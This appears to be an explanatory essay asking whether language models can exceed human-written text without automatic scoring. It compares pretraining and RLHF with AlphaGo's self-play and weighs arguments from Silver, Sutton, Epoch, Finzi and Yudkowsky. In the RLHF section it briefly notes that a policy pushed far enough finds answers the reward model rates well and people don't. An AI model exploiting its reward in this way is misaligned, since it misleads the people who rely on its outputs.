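# Can language models improve beyond human text without a checkable reward?

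## How language models learn from text, and how Go programs learned from winning

Large language models, which run ChatGPT and similar assistants, are neural networks that take a stretch of text and assign a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Developers train them first on a huge amount of writing, most of it by people, and then on tasks and answers that come with some kind of score. It is disputed whether such a model can become better than the people whose writing it learned from at work that can't be scored automatically. Much of the dispute is about a comparison with the board game Go. Go programs surpassed the best human players, and the strongest did so without learning from any human games. But the rules of Go determine who wins each game, and no comparable rules exist for judging an essay or a piece of advice.

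### Predicting the next token

The first stage of training is pretraining. Software splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words; GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,277 of them. In the video lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, uses the example of FineWeb, a public dataset of about 15 trillion tokens from filtered web pages. During training, the network receives a short stretch of this text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software then adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. In Karpathy's illustration, one small adjustment raises the right token's probability from 3% to 4% and slightly lowers the probabilities of its rivals. Training repeats this process across the whole dataset.

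The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For each token it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what really came next, averaged over the data:

L = − average of log p(next token | tokens before it)

The loss on a token is 0 if the model gave it probability 1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. So the loss is large when the model gave very little probability to a token that the writer used.

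Suppose that at some point in a text 70% of writers continue with A and 30% with B. If the model gives A the probability q, its average loss there is −0.7·log q − 0.3·log(1−q). The loss is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1−q), which gives q = 0.7 and a loss of 0.611. The loss is higher if the model splits its probability evenly (0.693) or favors A too strongly (0.765 at q = 0.9 and 1.389 at q = 0.99). For any number of options, the loss is the sum of the entropy of the data, which no model can remove, and the KL divergence between the data's frequencies and the model's probabilities, which is zero only when the two match.

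That calculation doesn't depend on whether A is true. If A is a popular misconception and B is correct, the best prediction is still 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. But the frequencies do depend on everything earlier in the text. After a page that reads like a medical journal, the split might be 5 to 95, and a good predictor will match that split.

After pretraining, a model continues documents but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers therefore collect conversations in which people write the replies an assistant should give, and train the model further on those. This is called fine-tuning on demonstrations, or supervised fine-tuning. The loss is the same, so it is again lowest when the model matches the frequencies in its data, which now come from the people who wrote the demonstrations. Karpathy compares this stage to studying the worked solutions in a textbook, and says the resulting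 model imitates experts rather blindly.

### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning the model writes the answers itself. Write π(y|x) for the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x; seen this way, the model is a policy. Training samples an answer, obtains a reward r for it, and moves the weights in the direction

r · (slope of log π(y|x))

This is the fine-tuning step, except that the model writes the answer instead of a person, and the reward multiplies the step. Developers usually subtract the average reward first, so that better-than-average answers become more likely and worse ones become less likely.

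Karpathy gives the example of a school problem in which Emily buys three apples and two oranges for $13, each orange costs $2, and the student must find the price of an apple. There are many ways to write out the solution, which is $3, and he argues that a human annotator can't know which of them to put in the training data. A step that is trivial for a person may be too hard for the network to make in a single token, and the reverse also happens. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The model makes many attempts, and a program compares each final answer with the key, so nobody has to judge the steps. Training then raises the probability of the attempts that reached the right answer (four of fifteen in his sketch). This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the check can also be a unit test for code or a proof checker for a theorem.

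Most requests to a language model have no answer key, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer y a score r(y). It usually assumes that the probability of someone preferring y₁ to y₂ is 1/(1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁))), so a larger difference in score means a stronger expected preference for the higher-scoring answer. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to produce answers that score well under the reward model, which can score any text at almost no cost. But the reward model predicts opinions from a limited sample of comparisons, and if training raises the policy's score high enough, the policy will find answers that the reward model rates well and people don't.

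Developers therefore charge the policy for moving. If π is the model before this stage and π' the model after it, training looks for the π' that maximises

average reward under π' − β · KL(π' ‖ π)

where β sets the price of departing from π. The best possible policy has a simple form:

π'(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is the answer because, for each prompt, the objective can be rewritten as β·log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π' and the formula's right-hand side. Z(x) does not depend on π', so the objective is highest when the divergence is at its minimum of zero, which happens when π' equals the right-hand side.

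If B is the correct answer in the earlier 70/30 split, and a checker gives B a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0, then B's share rises from 30% to 54% with β = 1. It reaches 76% with β = 0.5 and 96% with β = 0.25. Copying the frequencies is no longer the best policy, because the reward adds information about which answer is correct.

But the formula only multiplies probabilities that π already assigns, so an answer with probability zero under π keeps probability zero whatever its reward. Language models rarely give any string exactly zero, so the practical problem is rarity. An answer that starts at one in a billion needs a factor of roughly a billion to compete, and training has to sample it at least once before it can raise its probability. The formula also describes only one round. If developers take π' as the new starting point and repeat, the exponents add up and the policy can move further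 from π. The same rule applies to a reward from a proof checker and one from an annotator's passing taste, so whether the result is *better* depends entirely on what the reward measures.

### AlphaGo: imitation first, then winning

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. A player has around 250 legal moves per turn over some 150 turns, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). No computer can search every possible sequence of moves. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, recalled in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *David Silver* that in 2000 the world's strongest Go program lost to a nine-year-old who had given it nine free moves.

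AlphaGo first learned by imitation, in nearly the same way as a language model. Its first network learned to predict the next move in games between strong human players on the KGS server, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games. On positions it hadn't seen, it picked the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. Small gains in this accuracy brought large gains in playing strength.

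Silver and colleagues then copied the network's weights into a second network and trained it by self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The imitation stage had moved the weights along the slope of log p(a|s), where s is the position and a is the move a human chose. The self-play stage multiplied the same slope by z, where a is now the network's own move and z is +1 if the player who made it went on to win and −1 otherwise. No term in the update penalized the new network for moving away from the imitation network. After 10,000 batches of 128 games, which took a day on 50 graphics processors, the new network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best previous network trained only on human moves had won 11% against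 Pachi.

The complete program combined its networks with a tree search, a procedure that tries out promising continuations and keeps statistics on how they turn out. The 2016 paper reports that the imitation network worked better than the self-play network as a source of candidate moves for the search, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. The paper suggests this may be because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

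Human games were not enough, however, for learning to judge positions. A network trained on them to predict the winner largely memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and trained the network on those. Its errors on seen and new positions were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

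AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, the first time a program had beaten a professional on even terms in the full game. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. In the second game, AlphaGo's Move 37 placed a stone on the fifth line, though players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth. Silver remembers Go players wondering whether the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo learned from games whose results were scored without error, but it still misjudged some positions in unfinished games. Silver told the Lex Fridman Podcast that in roughly one game in five it developed what the team called a delusion, a misjudgement that lasted for tens of moves. Lee's one win came after he had steered the program into a delusion.

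### AlphaGo Zero: the rules alone

AlphaGo had started from human games, so its victories couldn't show whether it had needed them. Silver has called the human data an "expedient step", a way to progress faster and to understand the system's parts separately. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, tested a program without that data. The program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random weights and random moves.

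It has one network with two outputs: a probability p for each move, and an estimate v of who will win. At every turn a tree search runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The network steers the search, and the share of simulations that goes to each move gives a new set of probabilities, s, usually much stronger than p. The program plays from s until the game ends, and the rules give the result z. Training then lowers

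(z − v)² − Σ s·log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Every thousand training steps the newest network plays 400 games against the current best, and it takes over the production of training games only if it wins more than 55% of them.

The second term is the next-token loss again, but its target comes from search instead of human text. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learns by imitation, training its network to match its own play after looking ahead. Each time the network catches up with the search, the search improves too, because it uses the network, and its play is again better than the network's alone. The results of finished games keep this process tied to winning. I think contrasting "imitation" with "reinforcement learning" makes it easy to miss that the form of the loss matters less than whether the play or text being copied is better than what the model already produces.

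AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and at 72 hours it defeated that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero used 4 of Google's machine-learning chips in that match, and the older version used 48. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. It also kept hand-built input features and other parts of the older design, so the score is not a clean measure of the effect of human data.

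A better-controlled comparison appears earlier in the paper. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of identical architecture to predict the moves in the KGS games. On a separate set of professional games it picked the human's move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-play network after three days. Yet the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours. The network that was better at predicting people was worse at Go. (The main text also credits the human-trained network with better predictions of who won the professional games, but the paper's own error figures point the other way, 0.207 against 0.177 for self-play.)

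AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game, yet it agreed with professionals on 49.0% of their moves, so a good deal of what people know about Go follows from the rules and enough practice. It found several standard corner sequences on its own and later came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners meet almost at once.

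Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength also came from looking ahead during play. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network alone, without looking ahead, was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent wins about three games in four.

According to the 2017 paper, human data "may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner", an idea later taken up in the argument about language models. The computer scientist Satinder Singh similarly wrote, in a commentary quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), that systems based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how a successor,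 AlphaZero, extended the method beyond Go. By Silver's account, AlphaZero defeated the world's strongest chess programs.

### What Go supplied

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it had perfect knowledge of the rules, including the legal moves in every position and the exact position that follows each move. This allowed the program to search by trying a line of play, seeing where it led and taking it back, all with little computing time. At every turn, the search gave the network a better move to copy. In Dwarkesh's *Eric Jang*, an interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo on a sabbatical, the host contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning in language models, which has to work out which of 100,000 or more tokens led to the right answer.

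The final result of a Go game is indisputable and needs no human judge, but only because the programs train under suitable scoring rules. As Jang explains, human players stop when both think the game is over, then agree on which stones are dead. If they disagree, they play on. Go programs train under the Tromp-Taylor rules instead, which count stones and enclosed empty points mechanically. Under these rules a hopeless group still scores until the opponent captures it, so the program has to play out endings that people would skip. Silver and colleagues trained with this scoring because human scoring isn't well defined while boundaries remain open, then returned to Chinese rules for the matches. The substitution worked because the two scoring methods nearly always give the same winner once the players have settled the board.

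A program that plays against itself can also generate unlimited games. The first AlphaGo used a fixed set of 160,000 human games, while AlphaGo Zero's longer run produced about 180 times as many. Self-play games also suit the program's training because they contain the positions it currently reaches and the mistakes it makes.

Finally, a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. If it played a much weaker or much stronger player, it would win or lose nearly every game, so z would hardly vary and would give little information about which moves were good. In self-play, one side wins and the other loses every game, and each improvement makes the next opponent stronger. The first AlphaGo got its opponents from its pool of earlier versions, while AlphaGo Zero always played its current best network against itself.

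DeepMind's researchers were fairly careful about how widely they expected this approach to apply. Silver and colleagues described it as most directly applicable to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both see the whole board. In its announcement, DeepMind (2017) hoped for wider use, but still on "structured problems" such as protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials.

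## The case that human text sets a ceiling

AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong players and then learned from winning. In *Intro to Large Language Models*, a talk for a general audience, Karpathy (2023) said that AlphaGo could improve on its own because checking who won is automatic, reliable and takes little compute. Language in general has no such signal. A model might improve itself in narrow areas where a program can check the result, but whether it can do so in general is an open question.

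That argument implies a ceiling only if we also assume that a program trained by imitation can't surpass the people it imitates. If so, a language model can't get past AlphaGo's first stage, imitating humans, on any task that nobody can score.

The fullest statement of this view is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by David Silver of the AlphaGo team and Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto. It circulated in April 2025 as a chapter for a forthcoming MIT Press book. Silver and Sutton grant that imitation reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but write that on its own it "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important subjects. In their account, reinforcement learning mastered Go, chess, poker and many video games, which are closed problems with precisely defined rewards, but never extended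 to open-ended ones. They argue that language models could handle open-ended problems by learning from human data, but that this shift gave up the ability to discover new knowledge independently. They want to recover that ability while keeping the breadth of language models.

Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started from about a hundred thousand human proofs, then generated a hundred million more, using a proof checker to verify them. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

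People who say human text sets a ceiling usually mean several things at once: that an imitator can only match its sources, that human raters can't reward ideas they fail to appreciate, that useful text is running out, and that undiscovered facts aren't in any text. The evidence for these claims differs a good deal.

### Matching the sources

The case for a ceiling is sound as far as the pretraining objective goes. Pretraining pushes a model to match the frequencies in its training text, so a perfect predictor of human writing would write as people do, mistakes included. The objective does not favour an answer for being better than what people would have written.

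However, "the sources" are many different people. A model that matched the frequencies of human text everywhere could continue a chemistry paper, a Brazilian contract and a sonnet, each about as well as the people who write them. No single person can do all three, so the model would have more breadth than any individual, though not necessarily more depth.

The result also describes only the trained model's probabilities, not how they are used to choose text. If 70% of writers would continue a text with A and 30% with B, a model that samples from its probabilities picks A 70% of the time, while a model that always picks the most likely continuation picks A every time. If A is right, the second model is more reliable than a typical writer in the group. If A is a popular misconception, that model is wrong every time, even though 30% of the writers were right. Such a model can therefore exceed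 individual ability and still be limited by the majority's judgement. Researchers have built models that outperform the sources they imitate.

AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it looks. Its self-play network overtook a network of the same design trained on human games, which shows that the game itself provided better training than human play did. This result doesn't show how far imitation could get in a medium as varied as writing. Silver and Sutton at first qualify their claim with "likely" and limit it to imitation in isolation. Later in the essay they drop both qualifications and write that agents trained on human data and human ratings "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", which is a stronger claim than the mathematics of prediction supports.

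### What raters can recognise

Human feedback is supposed to take a model past imitation by scoring its outputs. Silver and Sutton object to scores based on what they call prejudgement, where an expert decides whether a health assistant's advice or a proposed experiment is good before anyone has followed the advice or run the experiment. They say that prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent can't discover a strategy that the rater undervalues.

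The formula for training with a reward and a KL penalty shows how this would happen. Suppose B, which starts at 30%, is the better answer, but raters prefer A and give it a reward of 1 against 0 for B. With β = 0.25, training cuts B's share from 30% to 0.8%. The same calculation took B to 96% when the rewards were reversed. Training favors whichever answer the raters prefer, so a wrong rating makes the better answer less likely than it was before training. For example, a panel of professionals asked to score moves in advance would quite possibly have marked down AlphaGo's Move 37. AlphaGo could learn to play such moves because its reward depended only on the result of the game, not on human scores for each move.

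But the ceiling here is what raters can recognise, which may be well above what they can produce. A mathematician can follow a proof she would never have found, and an editor can pick the better of two openings without being able to write either. If a model produces many attempts and people reliably pick the best, training on their ratings can make it write better than they do. How much better depends on the gap between recognising and producing, which surely varies between tasks. The gap is large for a short proof but may be close to nothing for a five-year research plan, since an expert who can't foresee the results can't tell a brilliant plan from a plausible one.

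Human appreciation also changes. As Silver and Sutton mention, AlphaZero's discoveries altered the way people play chess and Go. People who had seen what the unfamiliar moves led to were in a better position to judge them. So the weakness lies in judging before the consequences arrive, and much less in the fact that a person does the judging. (Karpathy made a separate complaint in 2024, about the reward models that stand in for the raters.)

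### How much text is left

Silver and Sutton write that developers have used up most of the data that could improve a strong model, or soon will, and that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing". They give no measurements for either claim. The research institute Epoch has tried to measure how much data there is. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised June 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. With central values of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which accounts for the uncertainty in each number, gives 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

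Much of this text is of poor quality. The researchers judge that, after removing duplicates, developers could use 10% to 40% of it without much loss of performance. But developers can usefully train a model on the same text more than once, which the researchers treat as multiplying the stock by three to five. With both adjustments, they estimate an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens.

In 2024 the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. A forty-fold increase at that pace takes a little over four years, so the paper's median estimate is that a single training set would require the entire stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. That date comes somewhat earlier if developers train models on more text than is efficient for their size, which they often do to make the finished model cheaper to run.

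This is a forecast of when a trend in data use has to stop, and it doesn't cover how capable a model will be at that point. A model could surpass the people who wrote its training text before the text runs out, or fall short of them while some text is still unused. Villalobos and colleagues think progress might continue through model-generated text, other kinds of data, and methods that learn more from each token. They estimate that the web's images amount to another 300 trillion tokens and its video to another 1,350 trillion.

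In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". His former student Khurram Javed argues that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good, and asks who would generate it if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. For example, training a drone to navigate by echolocation would first require an expert who knew what the right training data looked like. Sutton's own reason is that the world is vastly more complex than any program that imitates it, so the data such a program generates reflects a simpler world and will be wrong about the real one.

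The interviewer, Sonya Huang, replied with the fair point that several self-driving car companies trained their systems mainly in simulation and then adapted them to real roads. Javed answered that engineers had built those simulators and kept repairing them whenever the real world revealed a fault. He would rather have the agent learn a simulator from experience and repair it itself.

Javed's point about human experts seems too strong, because it would also rule out AlphaGo Zero. The people who programmed the rules of Go into it didn't need to know what good play looked like, and the program learned that from data it generated itself. Sutton's point is harder to answer. The rules of Go define the game completely, so nothing in a real game could contradict them, but nobody has a program that complete for most of what people write about. Sutton gave the example of the two investors in front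 of him. He cared what they were thinking, and he couldn't have learned it from synthetic data. A writer who wants to know what readers think is in much the same position.

### Facts that nobody has written down

Silver and Sutton argue that existing human data can't contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond what people understand. They imagine an agent that learned to reason from the human thought and expert answers of its time. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem by spirits in things, a thousand years ago by God, three hundred years ago by Newton's mechanics, and fifty years ago by quantum mechanics. Each change required people to form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their principles in light of the results. They say an agent without that contact with reality, however sophisticated, would become an "echo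 chamber" of existing knowledge.

This argument is largely convincing for physics. An agent that had read every book in existence in 1725 would have had no measurements of the light that atoms give off, because nobody had made them. It could not have worked out by thought alone that quantum mechanics was the right theory among the many it could have invented. But a physicist confined to a library would have been no better off. The limit applies to anyone who stops observing, and it moves when people publish new observations and developers train new models on them. A model that only reads would then learn about the world as fast as people investigate it.

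Other discoveries have come from evidence that was already written down. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses from positions that Tycho Brahe had recorded. No text stated this conclusion before Kepler, but Brahe's tables contained enough evidence to reach it.

Theorems are an even clearer case, because they follow from axioms that are already in print, and proving them takes no new observation of the world. AlphaProof needed computation and a checker to identify which attempts had worked, but it ran no physical experiments. So the list of things that "existing human data" can't contain mixes facts that someone must measure with conclusions that someone must work out, and these require very different things of a language model.

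### The argument from information theory

There is a formal version of the ceiling that appears to rule out both. Write W for the state of the world, X for all the text a model learns from, and Y for anything made from that text alone: the model's weights, the essays it writes, even its verdicts on its own essays. The mutual information I(W;X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces one's uncertainty about W. Because Y depends on the world only through the text, the data processing inequality applies:

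I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X)

The proof is short. The information that X and Y together carry about W can be split in two ways:

I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y)

The term I(W;Y|X) is the information Y adds about the world for someone who already has the text. It is zero because Y came from the text and perhaps some random numbers independent of W. The last term can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

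Suppose W is the result of a coin toss, and the only record of it comes from a witness who is right 90% of the time. The record carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss, out of a possible 1. A model can summarise the record, debate it with copies of itself or write long commentary on it, but its output will still carry at most 0.53 bits about the toss unless it gets more evidence from another witness or the coin itself.

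This argument is decisive for measurements that nobody has taken, but it is much weaker as a case for a general ceiling on what a model can do. One reason is that X is all the text, and no expert has read more than a small fraction of it. So even by this argument, the limit is the combined record of humanity, which is far above the level of any individual author.

Mutual information also fails to count what AlphaGo Zero gained by playing Go against itself. Someone who knew the rules and had unlimited computing power could work out the best move in every position, and would have no uncertainty left for the games to reduce. By this measure, AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games of self-play added zero bits about good play. Yet the network played at random before those games and could beat the best players alive after them.

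### What computation adds

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) start from this puzzle in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, using AlphaZero as their example. A short program for learning chess ends up with megabytes of strategy in its weights, yet both standard theories of information imply that it has created almost no information. They argue that this is because the theories assume an observer with unlimited computing power. For a real observer, having a description of the AlphaZero algorithm is very different from having the result of running it for thousands of hours of hardware time.

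They therefore define information relative to a time limit T. Among all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X and run within T, take the one with the smallest total

|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The second term counts the bits needed to specify the data once one has the program. It measures what still looks random to this observer, and they call it time-bounded entropy. The length of the winning program is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that the observer can extract. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, and an endlessly repeated pattern has little of either. Data scores high on epiplexity when it takes a long program to predict it well.

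Both quantities can grow through computation alone. A secure random-number generator, if one exists, stretches a short seed of k bits into a long string of n bits. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the seed and would find only k bits of randomness, but for an observer with any realistic amount of computing power, the string has nearly n bits. The new information in this example is useless, but it shows that computation can create information for a limited observer.

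Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to study when computation produces something worth learning. These are rows of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule sets every cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers took random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They compared three rules whose programs are almost the same length and take the same amount of computation to run. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the output from random noise. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly throughout training, and the models learned a large amount of structure.

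The inequality I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X) holds in all of these cases, but it doesn't measure what the models gained. The experiment is encouraging for a model that learns from its own output, though generating more text doesn't guarantee improvement. The process that generates the text has to produce structure that the model can learn.

A second experiment kept the information fixed and changed only its order. The researchers trained one model on chess games written as the list of moves followed by the final board, and another on the same games with the final board first. The second task is harder because the model has to work out how the position could have come about. The second model had both a higher loss and a higher estimated epiplexity. After further training, the two models did about equally well at chess puzzles, but the second was clearly more accurate at judging which side stood better.

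This doesn't abolish the ceiling, and the same paper has a result that supports it. Suppose the loss of a very large model falls with the number of training tokens x as (x/D₀)^(−β) above some floor, as it roughly does in practice, with D₀ and β depending on the kind of data. One estimate of epiplexity is the area between the falling loss curve and its final value. Adding up that area over a dataset of D tokens gives

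β/(1−β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

If β is 0.3, for example, doubling the data raises this quantity by about 62%. Beyond a certain point, extra computing power doesn't raise it at all. A fixed body of text therefore contains a fixed amount of structure for a predictor to find, which makes the worry about running out of text more precise. But nothing ties that limit on structure to the ability of the people who wrote the text.

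Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, whatever its content, and doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task. Epiplexity also doesn't depend on whether the content is true. Medieval theology, for example, has intricate structure that a model can learn. A model that spent a century computing its implications would know much more theology, but it would have no more reason to doubt the premises unless they contradicted one another.

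Open-ended writing depends partly on reasoning and partly on facts about people. Thinking harder about what it has already read can in principle let a model find the gap in an argument, notice that two sources conflict, or see that a plan's third step undoes its first. But whether readers will find an essay moving, or a patient will keep to a diet, depends on the people involved. Past writing contains a lot of evidence about such things, but some of them can only be learned by trying.

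### Rewards from consequences

Silver and Sutton's remedy is to let the agent act and learn from grounded rewards, which come from the effects of its actions in the world instead of from someone's opinion of them beforehand. A health assistant could learn from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. An agent looking for stronger materials could use tensile strength measured in a simulator. Silver and Sutton list dozens of other candidates, including costs, error rates, crop yields, profits and likes.

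People can also supply grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty is describing a consequence of the recipe, while an expert who reads the recipe and predicts the cake will be good is prejudging it.

No single signal would produce an assistant that does what its user wants, so Silver and Sutton sketch a scheme with two levels. A neural network computes a single reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. For a fitness goal, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and for learning Spanish it might use exam results. The agent learns to increase that reward. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and those reports adjust how the network selects and combines the signals. A small amount of human data would therefore guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

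The difficulty returns when the measurements are combined into one reward. Suppose the reward adds thousands of steps to hours of sleep. A plan that leads to 12,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep then beats one that leads to 8,000 steps and 8 hours, by 18 to 16. If an hour of sleep counts three times as much, the second plan wins by 32 to 30. Measuring steps or sleep further won't settle the right weight, because it depends on what the user cares about and on effects that may take years to show.

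The scheme relies on the user's satisfaction to settle this, so human judgement is still the final test. A user's judgement is better suited to this than a rater's because it comes after the consequences, but people can be satisfied with things that are bad for them. Silver and Sutton accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They compare the process to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system, but this depends on the user noticing in time.

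Go also produces results quickly. AlphaGo Zero collected 4.9 million finished games in its first three days. A health assistant with 100,000 users, each of whom provides one meaningful outcome every six months, would need more than 24 years to collect as many. The actual wait should be shorter, since daily measurements would help and a language model starts out knowing a great deal about health. But some consequences are slow to appear whatever the method. Silver and Sutton suggest that a climate agent might learn from measurements of carbon dioxide, which respond slowly to any one intervention and to everything else happening at the same time. They count the slowness of physical trials as a possible safety benefit because it could limit how fast AI improves itself. That slowness is also a serious obstacle to repeating AlphaGo Zero's progress.

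The consequences of an essay aren't obvious. If the essay is meant to please a reader, the reader's enjoyment is the consequence, and an ordinary rating from that reader is already grounded. If it is meant to be right about whether a policy will work, the same rating is a prejudgement, and the grounded reward comes when someone has tried the policy. Whether a reward is grounded therefore depends on what the text is for, and many texts have several purposes at once. Advice and research plans fit the proposal best, since someone can act on them and see what happens.

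### What the proponents are building

Both men have since founded companies around these ideas. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, says it aims to build a superintelligence that learns endlessly and works out the foundations of knowledge for itself. The results supporting this goal come from board games and formal proof, where a program could check every outcome. They don't show that an agent can learn this way to do well at something without an exact check.

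Sutton and Javed run Oak Lab, and were still hiring their first small team when they spoke to Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm. Sutton said he had discussed investing with the firm that day. Their position is milder than the slogan about a ceiling. Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. Javed has no objection to any amount of pretraining. They object that the weights stop changing once the model is in use, so it can't learn from what happens to it.

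The obstacle is that a network which updates itself on one new example after another tends to lose what it learned before. Sutton called this "totally curable". Part of his cure is to give every weight its own learning rate, which the system also learns, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. The other part is continual backprop, an algorithm he and his colleagues published in *Nature*, which keeps adding new units with random weights so that the network can keep learning. He hopes to get the two working together "in the next couple years". Javed says developers couldn't add these methods to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch.

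Sutton also said that the field has no example of a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it, because programmers supply the model in Go and in mathematics. That claim is too broad, since his essay with Silver cites MuZero, a 2019 system that mastered Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built from abstractions that the system has discovered for itself, and Oak Lab would have to demonstrate models of that kind. Javed expects the new approach to perform worse than today's systems before it performs better, and he thinks this is why the large laboratories won't pursue it. For the same reason, an outsider couldn't infer much from poor early results at Oak Lab about whether he and Sutton are right.

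## The case that predicting text can surpass its authors

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI best known for his warnings about superhuman systems, argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. He therefore thinks that predicting all the text on the internet keeps getting harder past the level of the smartest person who wrote any of it. He rejects the view of a language model as a copy of the people who wrote its training text, which the claim that an imitator can only match its sources relies on.

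### When predicting is harder than writing

Yudkowsky argues that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. His simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. Whoever wrote "10403, 101, 103" picked two primes and multiplied them. A predictor reads from left to right, so it has to factor 10403 to predict what comes next. With primes of several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply them at once, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT model to manage this for large primes.

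Ordinary text has milder versions of the same asymmetry. Scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to report what happened, but a predictor has to forecast the result. An author may revise a page for days, but the model has to predict each token of the finished version in a single pass through its layers. Even mistakes can be hard to predict, because doing so takes detailed knowledge of the writer. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who guesses a person's errors and plays them correctly, but isn't necessarily as error-prone as that person.

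Better predictions lower the pretraining loss even when they surpass what the writers could have predicted. If a model gives the true result of an experiment a probability of 0.1, and then learns enough chemistry to give it 0.5, its loss on that token falls from 2.3 to 0.69, whether or not any chemist could have made the forecast.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, applies this to Tycho Brahe, whose tables Kepler used. It considers a model that has read only texts from before 1602, has never heard of Brahe, and must predict each position of Mars in his journal. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion, but the model would predict better if it could work out when Mars would appear to reverse direction in the sky, so training would strengthen any part of the network that helped with this.

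An incentive to learn something doesn't guarantee that a model learns it. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' backward motion tolerably well using circles moving on circles, so a model could also predict the motion of Mars without finding Kepler's ellipses. The same web page mentions studies in which models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Its main text, drafted in early 2025, describes language models as "not quite there yet", though a later note reports signs of novel mathematical work since then. The incentive can also be very weak. Lists of prime products make up a tiny part of the web, so learning to factor numbers would hardly reduce the average loss.

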